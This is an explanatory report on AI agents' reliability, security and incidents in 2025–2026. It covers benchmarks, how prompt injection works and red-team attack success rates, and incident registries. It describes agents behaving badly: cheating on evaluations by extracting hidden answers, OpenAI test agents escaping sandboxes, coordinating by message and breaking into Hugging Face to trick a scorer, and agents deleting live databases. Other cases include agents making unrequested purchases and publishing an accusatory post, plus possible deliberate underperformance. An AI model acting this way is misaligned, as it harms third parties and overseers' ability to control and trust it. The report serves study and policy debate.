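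Failures also cluster on particular tasks instead of occurring independently in each run. METR examined GPT-5's performance on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to the time horizon it had then estimated for the model. GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would be expected to succeed in all six runs on only one task in 64.

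If a company's agent always does the same job, a few trials can show whether it does that job well. A company that plans to deal with failures by running the agent again will benefit only on tasks with mixed results, because there are other tasks that the model always fails.

### A simulated shop

Customer service is one of the fields where companies sell agents most actively. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested models as support staff for CoreCraft, a fictional online retailer of computer parts. The agents had MCP tools for searching and updating records of customers, products, orders and support tickets. People with experience in customer support wrote the 150 tasks, which ranged from counting a month's refunds to working out why the parts in an order didn't fit together.

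In December 2025 the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro came next, and every other model was more than ten percentage points behind those three. Developers have since released several newer models.

The weaker models made mistakes using the tools. One task was to list customers who had bought a recalled circuit board. Two models put the board's name in a field meant for its product number instead of looking up the number. In another task, a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the database spelled as one word. Three models got no results and told the customer that the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious and searched by product name instead. The calculation with independent steps leaves out this kind of recovery.

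Stronger models mostly failed to draw an obvious conclusion. GPT-5 had to find support tickets that belonged under "returns". It retrieved a ticket from a parent who wanted a refund for a package that had arrived, which a child had bought without permission. GPT-5 did not move the ticket, although a refund for delivered goods means a return. The agent would have received no error message, and a shop might not find the mistake until the parent wrote again.

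All the researchers work for Surge AI, which built the simulated shop for both training and testing models. Results that show plenty of room for improvement therefore also help promote the company's product. Another language model graded the answers using detailed instructions written by people, so some grades may be wrong. The specific failures are easier to trust than the overall score because readers can judge them for themselves.

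Ritchie and colleagues suggest that companies limit their agents to a few steps because of failures like these. That may be part of the reason, but the test did not vary how closely a person supervised the agent, so it cannot show how often a human check would have caught the errors.

### Full completion and partial credit

The success rate in the CoreCraft test counts only finished tasks. Other tests give credit for part of the work, and the two kinds of score can differ greatly. Suppose an agent has to find an invoice, copy four figures into a spreadsheet and send the file to a colleague, and it does everything except send the file. It scores 83% if each of the six actions earns one point, but zero if only finished tasks count.

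Partial credit helps developers see which part of a task needs work. A customer who wants to let the agent work unsupervised needs to know how often it completes the whole task and how much harm a half-finished job can do. An agent that books a flight but fails to book the hotel could leave its user worse off than if it had never started.

Ritchie and colleagues explain that a customer-service test called τ-bench measures whether an agent succeeds consistently over several attempts, whereas many tests count its best one. An agent that succeeds on 60% of runs could solve the same 60% of tasks every time, or it could succeed at random, in which case it would get a given task right four times in a row only 13% of the time. Both agents would have the same average score, but only the first would be dependable on the tasks it can do.

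### Operating a computer through the screen

Computer use adds difficulties that tests with ready-made tools avoid. In the CoreCraft test, an agent could request a customer's record directly. An agent that works through the screen has to find the search box, click on it, type the name and read the result from an image. OSWorld, a benchmark first published in 2024, tests agents' computer use on complete operating systems (Ubuntu, Windows and macOS), with tasks in office software, system settings and creative programs. OSWorld attributes failures mainly to difficulty locating the right item on the screen and not knowing how a particular program works.

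Results from coding do not carry over directly to other domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to computer use, self-driving and other fields, using data that METR considered less robust than its own software tests. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A model with a time horizon of a working week in software could therefore have trouble with a form that takes an office worker ten minutes.

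### Judgment and real research work

METR's November update also included tasks without a checkable answer. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Before Claude Opus 5.5's release in September, METR (2026) had given it five tasks, including a test of conceptual reasoning and a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on a limited budget.

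A likely reason for the weakness is how companies train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. It is harder to apply to choosing a research topic, whose value may not be clear for months.

AI companies' internal records show how agents perform on real work rather than on tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that, between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves a finished model to users.

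By these figures, OpenAI's agents had a 50% horizon of roughly two to four hours or slightly less on real work in October, while METR's tests at the time suggested about a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam considers this gap a sign that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. A projection from benchmarks gives almost nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure.

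Naam is right that the benchmark figures do not describe ordinary work, but part of the gap comes from how the two sides measure a task. METR times people who are new to a project. Naam acknowledges that someone who knows the project well may need as little as a tenth of the time, so a task that METR counts as a week's work could take a company's own staff about half a day. That would account for most of the gap at 50% success.

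The gap at 80% is wider and harder to interpret. Naam projected the nine-hour figure from a general index of ability, while the longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Real requests can also be unclear or impossible. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for this, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain. The records are still strong evidence that in late 2026 agents often failed at tasks that would take a researcher a few hours.

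### How prompt injection works

The tests so far measure how agents perform when nobody is trying to mislead them. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in what an agent reads. This is possible because a language model receives the user's request, the developer's rules and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and has to work out which parts are instructions to follow. It lacks a boundary between commands and data as firm as the one in ordinary software.

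The danger depends on what the agent can do after it reads the text. Suppose the online shop uses an agent to sort customers' emails, and one email contains a hidden instruction to send out the customer list. If the agent can only label emails, it might file the message in the wrong folder, but if it can also open the customer database and send messages, it could send out the list. The shop can therefore reduce the possible damage by removing a permission, even if it cannot make the model more resistant to such instructions.

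Removing permissions makes agents less useful to people who want them to read their email and act on it. This trade-off is severe for browser agents, because anyone can write a web page, and the agent may visit it while the user is logged in to a bank or an employer's systems.

### Measuring resistance to attack

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition in which people tried to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 realistic scenarios. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded, with results including unauthorised access to data and improper financial transactions.

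This is a success rate of about 3.3%, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had this chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts 29% of the time, and at least once in 100 attempts 97% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from failures and reuse what works, so the researchers also tested 19 models with a selection of the strongest attacks. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, and larger and more capable models were not much more resistant.

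Participants in the competition could see how an agent responded and try again. A criminal who plants text on a web page may never learn whether it worked, but one page can reach thousands of agents, and the attack succeeds if only a few follow its instructions. A resistance score is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers state how many attempts they allowed and whether attackers could adapt to the defence. The results are from 2025, and later models may resist the same attacks better. Because developers can train models against known attacks, testing whether that resistance is general requires new attacks by skilled people.

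### Agents that go beyond their task

An agent can also break its limits when no attacker is involved. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffolding. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

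The horizon then depended on how METR treated these runs. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It completes 40 honestly, completes 20 by cheating and fails 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR drops those runs, and 60% if cheating counts as success. The same behaviour could therefore give the model a horizon shorter than, equal to or longer than the length of these tasks.

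For someone who wants to give an agent more autonomy, the cheating matters more than the horizon, because it shows that a capable model may break its instructions to get a good score. It is less certain that the model would do the same in ordinary work, because a test offers an unusually clear score to pursue, and METR notes that the wording of its instructions can affect how often models cheat. Users have described similar behaviour outside tests. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a late November 2026 commentary on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Zvi complains that the model often extends its task beyond what the user wanted and aims at whatever an AI grader would rate highly. This is one commentator's impression and a selection of other people's reactions, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

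### From the laboratory to the workplace

Test results depend on both the model and its scaffolding. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with scaffolding that used OpenAI's own features and 62.7% with the neutral scaffolding that the organisers use to compare models. A company that builds its own scaffolding for the model could get a different result from either.

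The tasks are also easier than much real work. A computer can score them automatically, agents seldom have to work with limited resources, and they don't deal with other people or agents. A single mistake rarely has severe consequences. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, uses METR's own list of differences to argue that its results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers. That conclusion goes too far, since progress on long software tasks is relevant to programming work, and success on real tasks rose in OpenAI's records over the same period. But a test in which mistakes have minor consequences is a poor guide to how an agent will handle payments or live databases.

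A model may also recognise that it is in a test. The CoreCraft shop sells parts from invented brands, and many security tests use made-up companies and easily found secrets. If a model behaves more cautiously when it notices such signs, its safety results will look better than its behaviour in use. It could also perform worse on purpose, for example to hide an ability that would lead its developer to restrict it. Researchers can make tests more realistic by using material from actual work, and can compare the results with records of deployed agents. Neither method can rule out the problem, because a model may behave differently without its output showing why.

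Outside testers also depend on the companies whose models they test. METR had ten working days of access to Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. Both companies therefore had a say in what the public learned, though this isn't evidence that either changed a finding.

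More realistic tests can be dangerous because an agent needs working tools, and sometimes a network connection, to show what it can do. If containment fails, the agent can affect people who never agreed to take part. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

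## Incident reports involving agents

The attack on Hugging Face is the best documented of several hundred public cases in which an agent caused damage, came under attack or went beyond its instructions. An incident report can establish that such an event happened, how someone noticed it and sometimes what caused it. It cannot show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many runs ended without trouble, and companies often choose which failures to make public. The number of reports depends on three things:

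reported incidents = number of runs × failure rate × share of failures reported.

An agent can have a worse public record than a less reliable one. Suppose one company's agent runs a million times and fails once in 10,000 runs, while a rival's agent runs 100,000 times and fails once in 1,000. Both agents fail 100 times, but the first company might report five of those failures and the second only two.

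### What incident databases count

General AI incident databases do not reliably separate agents from other systems. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to all its records. For *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues searched this database and a similar one, AIAAIC, and found 695 incidents in which a deployed agent failed the people using or encountering it. Their broad definition of an agent includes Alexa speakers and Tesla's Autopilot. In 65% of the incidents, a person was involved in every step the system took, as in an ordinary chat.

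Each database also lacks many incidents that the other contains. Of the incidents with "agent" in the title, AIAAIC had 20 and the AI Incident Database had 16, but only six appeared in both. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had left out, and found 23 that met their criteria. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, a third as many as it found.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents a catalogue specifically for agents and related autonomous systems. The catalogue contains 487 records of events made public between 2022 and 5 September 2026, and separates actual harm from demonstrations that harm was possible.

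| How the case became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| A failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A flaw or threat disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

More than half of the records are disclosures or demonstrations, so the total depends heavily on how much security researchers publish. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. Without those 75, the share involving actual harm rises from 24% to 31%.

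Among the same 336 registry records, harm occurred in 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems and 8% of those involving assistants. Kumar and colleagues reject this difference as evidence that autonomy increases harm, because the two groups contain different kinds of records. Attacks or failures in use make up 33 of the 59 records for fully autonomous systems, compared with seven of the 83 for assistants. Nearly all the other assistant records are harmless demonstrations and disclosures. Kumar and colleagues work for Anaconda, which sells products for securing agents, and they disclose this as a conflict of interest.

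METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers a narrower set of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR selected 18 from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards. Anthropic's models are prominent partly because Anthropic describes such behaviour in public. METR cannot rule out that companies failed to catch, or chose not to report, much more severe incidents.

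Published reports also leave out much of what an investigator would need. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) describes a ledger of 59 incidents kept by Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security products. The median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommended that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and details of an agent's tools for investigators. A year later, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on the views of 23 experts, found that there was still no standard for reporting security incidents involving agents.

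### Mistakes by products in use

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's live database while he was using it to build software, although he had declared a freeze and repeatedly told it to change nothing. The agent then reported that it had done so "without permission", as Wang and colleagues quote it. The founder made the deletion public within days. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

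The freeze was only an instruction, so the agent still had the technical permission to delete data. Separating the databases removes that permission during development.

Wang and colleagues describe several similar losses. A Cursor agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to step in. Google's Antigravity agent tried to clear one project's temporary files and deleted an entire drive partition, most of which the user could not recover. Someone asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and lost a folder with about 15 years of family photographs. Irreversible actions were rare in Anthropic's usage records, but the harm from a single one can outweigh all the benefit the user has had from the agent.

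Mistakes can also harm people who have never used the agent. In 2025 Amazon assigned its Kiro agent to fix a bug. The agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and called the outage a user error. In another case, an agent made by Lovable, a service for building apps, wrote a faulty access check that let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 apps were released with the fault before anyone noticed.

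### Attacks on agents

Many reported attacks on agents are demonstrations by researchers. On 25 July 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, told Perplexity that its Comet browser could follow instructions hidden on a web page. If a user asked for a summary of such a page, an attacker could have taken information from other accounts open in the browser. Brave published the finding on 20 August, saying that Perplexity's fix was still incomplete, and reported no victims.

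Kumar and colleagues classify a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot the same way. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make the assistant send out data without the user clicking on anything in the email. The paper about the flaw called it a "real-world" exploit, but no customer is known to have suffered harm, so the registry records it as a demonstration.

Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw were a more immediate danger because attackers had already published them. In February 2026 the security company Koi reported 341 malicious add-ons among the 2,857 it had checked in OpenClaw's public marketplace, about 12%. Many posed as useful tools and tried to install password-stealing software. An add-on runs with whatever access the user has given the agent, which on a personal computer can include email and saved files. The count does not measure how many people installed the malicious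 add-ons. OpenClaw's maintainers later began scanning add-ons for malware.

In another case, an attacker got into the control panel of a cryptocurrency trading agent and used deceptive instructions to make the agent transfer funds. According to Wang and colleagues, nobody saw the queued transfers until about $106,200 had left the wallet. The agent had permission to move money without approval, so its owner had no chance to stop the transfers.

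### People who use agents to attack others

An agent can also do harm by following its user's instructions. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code for espionage against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The attackers succeeded in breaking into a small number of them. They divided the work into harmless-looking tasks and told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions in each operation.

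Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, about two months before it told the public. It banned the accounts, notified the organisations and improved its detection of such attacks. Anthropic itself estimated the agent's share, and outsiders cannot check the estimate without the logs. The agent sometimes reported obtaining passwords that turned out not to work, which made it less useful to the attackers.

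Later reports show how uncertain the evidence can be when no company holds the agent's records or chooses to share them. Townsend's *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Spain's data protection agency was investigating a breach in which an agent allegedly logged in, found a weakness and reached personal data. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* reports that David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, told CNN that a group of agents had stolen a company's data and encrypted its files within 14 minutes. He did not name the company, and nobody has independently verified his account.

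### Agents that exceed their authority

Some agents go further than their users asked, even with no attacker involved. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. An agent built on OpenClaw submitted code to a project, and the volunteer maintainer rejected it because an AI had written it. The agent then researched the maintainer and published a post accusing him of discrimination. Wang and colleagues include both cases in their study. The agents could take these extra steps because Operator had access to a saved payment card and the OpenClaw agent had somewhere to publish.

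The most serious cases of this kind in 2026 happened while companies were training or testing models. The July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers, happened while OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to break into a piece of software to retrieve a hidden code. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already a public product, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an inquiry by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

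The agents were supposed to work alone, in sandboxes without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had also left out safeguards it applies to its products, to find out what the models could do. The agents exploited faults in an internal service for installing software. They used the service to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, which turned about 1,200 separate test runs into a loosely organised group. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

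Within four hours the agents had found a way to work out the hidden codes without solving the tasks. But they had read a public description of ExploitGym and expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. Greenblatt reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

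Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

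Hugging Face discovered the intrusion by OpenAI's agent before OpenAI did. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. Staff connected the alarm to the intrusion the next day, and the company admitted its involvement on 21 July.

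The disclosure came ten days after the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, but 70 days after an agent left the first unauthorised message, on 12 May. An OpenAI team had seen both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about the same activity, and the staff on duty let the test continue. The measured time to disclosure therefore depends heavily on which event it is counted from.

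OpenAI has since locked away the research model. The company now monitors the written reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

METR and Redwood's inquiry was independent but narrow. They took no payment and read about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the quality of its safeguards, the extent of the breach or the planned repairs. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independently led investigations whenever agents cause serious incidents.

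### Other cases in training and testing

News emerged in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had bypassed controls on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that the agent opened non-public files, with no sign of patient records among them. Carlson (2026), in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents*, lists the portal among systems that agents entered during training or evaluation. In other cases on the list, agents reached a research organisation's private data and altered a third party's database. Altering a database may be worse than reading private data, because the owner could act on false records before anyone finds the change.

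After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began a broad review of its models' activity. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This figure does not measure how many of those organisations suffered a breach or how many incidents occurred, since one organisation may have had several.

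Anthropic disclosed similar cases on 30 July. Anadolu Agency (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. The earliest tests took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios. OpenAI's agents were also involved in incidents with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which was running tests in July, and with the security company Irregular. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that OpenAI described these as separate from the Hugging Face attack, so a database should not merge them into one record.

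### Paused training and withheld releases

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its report on 26 August. Anthropic also stopped its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

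OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, with some abilities restricted. It was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities on its own risk scale. The Bulgarian news outlet Standart reports in *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* that Astra refuses advanced security tasks, such as writing working attacks on software flaws. OpenAI plans to loosen these restrictions for vetted security specialists.

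A second pause followed within weeks, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, which means the pause began on 20 September. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several ways out, some through previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI fixed these before restarting training without internet access.

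At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026) reports that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Reuters (2026) adds that it did not reliably stay within the scope its testers had authorised.

Neither pause stopped development for long. By late November people were using GPT-6.2 Astra, the model Zvi criticised for extending its tasks. Doubts about the repairs also remain. On 22 October METR and Redwood said they had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

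### A danger of autonomy, or of faulty set-ups?

Some people see these cases as evidence that autonomous agents are dangerous in general, because a capable system will go beyond its limits when that helps it complete a task. Others blame poor test design and excessive permissions, which engineers can correct.

OpenAI's records offer considerable support for blaming the set-up. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any of its models before the incident, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. The agents had little reason to stop, since the test gave them no safe way to report that a task seemed impossible. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

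The agents found working Hugging Face passwords on the public internet and took over a test application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Modal's technology chief, quoted in Willison (2026), said that the customer had let anyone on the internet run code there and that Modal's own platform was not compromised. Loose access controls also played a part in the Kiro and Replit cases, where the agent had more access than its task required.

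The strongest evidence for this view comes from a test that OpenAI designed after the attack. When the model ran with the instructions and scaffolding of the public ChatGPT product, its tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The test shows that the set-up matters a great deal, though it changed several things at once and OpenAI has an interest in the result. A hundredfold reduction may still be too small for a widely used product. If one run in 1,000 went wrong without the safeguards and one in 100,000 with them, an agent that runs ten million times a month would still cause 100 incidents a month.

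A faulty set-up also doesn't explain why the agents took the opportunity. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. One paused over such doubts until another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, which it treated as permission. Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. If he is right, an agent can cause serious harm without a hostile aim by putting its task ahead of its limits.

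Training seems to have strengthened this tendency. OpenAI found that agents probed their environment more and more often during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that some received rewards for answers they obtained this way. A model trained like this could also probe its environment in a well-designed test. GPT-6.1 Astra's failure in internal tests also suggests a problem in the model itself, and the escape in September happened after OpenAI had tightened its controls.

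Some agents read the message board, described the activity as unethical and left, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The attack involved hacking tasks, a very persistent model and an unusually large amount of computing, so it is a poor guide to how an agent that sorts invoices would behave.

The evidence fits a combination of the two explanations. Training made some models prone to exceed their authority, and permissions and monitoring determined how far they got. Restricting access is quicker than fixing the training, but OpenAI's agents kept finding flaws its engineers had missed. A company that relies on restrictions alone therefore has to find every important gap before its agents do.

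## Arguments and rules about agent autonomy

The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked unsupervised and reached systems that OpenAI had never meant them to use. Either closer supervision or tighter limits on access might have prevented the attack, and people who study or sell agents disagree about which matters more. They also disagree about whether the law should limit autonomy at all. The main AI laws of 2026 base duties on how powerful a model is or what a product is for, and mostly not on how much an agent does by itself.

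### Why risk might grow with autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue that the more control a user hands to an agent, the greater the risk to people. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into the following year. Chan and colleagues made a similar argument about agency in 2023.

An agent that works alone acts before anyone checks its decision. An employee can correct a refund that the online shop's agent only drafts, but if the agent also pays it, the employee learns of any mistake afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues recall a night in 1980 when American warning computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and recognised a false alarm. The example is a good argument for a human check before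 an irreversible act, though it is less relevant to an agent that sorts invoices.

Autonomous agents also tend to need wider permissions, because they cannot stop to ask for access they lack. An agent that can make purchases from a bank account could also empty it. One that operates a computer through its screen can delete files or use a saved payment card just as the owner would, so security software may not detect anything unusual.

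Errors have more chance to build up over longer chains of action. An agent can also do harm by combining steps that are safe separately, such as reading customer records and then sending an email. Chan and colleagues add that some harms appear only slowly. For example, a rent-setting algorithm may have helped to raise rents across the United States, even though no single recommendation would have looked serious enough to stop.

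Responsibility becomes harder to assign when the people who design a system are far removed from what it does. Chan and colleagues compare the problem to employment, where an employer can be liable for negligent hiring if an employee causes harm. The comparison is less helpful when different companies supply the model, the scaffolding and the instructions, because it is unclear which of them is the employer.

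Mitchell and colleagues used product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news articles to assess how five levels of agent autonomy affect 14 values, including privacy, accuracy and efficiency. They concluded that greater autonomy magnifies the risks to privacy, safety and security, though it also increases some benefits, such as the range of tasks an agent can take over. They reached this conclusion by reasoning and did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm.

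### What a ban on full autonomy would cover

Mitchell and colleagues propose a ban that is narrower than their general argument. It applies to "fully autonomous" agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond preset limits. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control.

Their scale is based on what the model controls in a program, whereas the L1 to L5 scale is based on the user's role. At the lowest level of their scale, the program simply displays the model's answer. At higher levels, the model chooses which tool to use and then whether to continue, and at the top it writes and runs new code. A coding agent routinely writes and runs new code, even if its user approves every command, so it could be near the top of their scale but at the bottom of the L1 to L5 scale.

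The phrase about limits set in advance probably exempts a coding agent in a secure sandbox. But OpenAI's agents were also in sandboxes until they found a way out, so a developer could build a fully autonomous agent without intending to. A law against developing such agents would therefore have to specify how strong the containment must be.

Some researchers want full autonomy because they hope it will help explain human intelligence. Others want it because they expect artificial general intelligence to require it, and expect such intelligence to help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such a system.

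Chan and colleagues suggest that society could agree on a threshold of agency and forbid systems above it in certain fields, such as energy, finance, health care, criminal justice and the military. They also mention a proposal for a regulator that would approve algorithms before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. A threshold would need a reliable measure of agency, which they list as future work.

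### Why others oppose general limits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a less alarmed view in *AI as normal technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They regard AI as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. New methods can appear quickly, but turning them into products takes longer, and organisations take longer still to change how they work.

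This process is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. A tool from the company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such failures, and the regulation that follows them, to keep complex AI out of high-stakes work for a long time. Agents face a similar obstacle in ordinary business, because a company cannot let one learn customer service by making thousands of costly mistakes with real customers.

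Even safe and useful technology can take decades to change work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Those figures predate most of the agents in use today, and Codex's fivefold growth in the first five months of 2026 shows that a new agent can gain users quickly. The historical argument is more persuasive about reorganising whole industries, and less reassuring about an agent that one employee installs in an afternoon and connects to the company's email.

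Narayanan and Kapoor want people to oversee agents, but they doubt that a person should approve every action. They argue that such approval removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer becomes "a rubber stamp" or the company loses business to a less careful competitor.

Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion from its logs, in which experienced Claude Code users approved fewer actions in advance and interrupted more often. It argues that a legal duty to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would prefer rules based on whether people can monitor an agent and step in.

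Anthropic sells agents and would gain from rules that let them work with fewer interruptions. Its evidence comes mainly from programmers, who can test an agent's output. The company acknowledges that in other fields, checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it. A tax adviser who watches an agent fill in a return may not notice a wrong deduction without redoing the return.

Mitchell and colleagues also worry that people get used to trusting a system that is usually right, which makes them more likely to trust it when it is wrong. Both sides expect tired or complacent reviewers to miss mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a reason to give agents less autonomy, while Anthropic, Narayanan and Kapoor see it as a reason to supervise them differently.

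### Can people supervise agents at scale?

Suppose the online shop's agent takes 400 actions a day and an employee needs 30 seconds to check each one, or three hours and 20 minutes in total. With three such agents, the checks would take ten hours a day, so the employee would have to skim the requests or approve some without reading them.

Asking only about irreversible actions would greatly reduce this burden. About 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. If the shop's agents were similar, the employee would review about ten requests a day instead of 1,200 and could give each one proper attention.

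This works only if the software recognises an irreversible action beforehand. A command that deletes a database is easy to flag, but an email that reveals a secret is harder because sending emails is routine. Harmless steps that combine into a harmful result, the danger Mitchell and colleagues describe, are even harder to flag because no single step would trigger a request.

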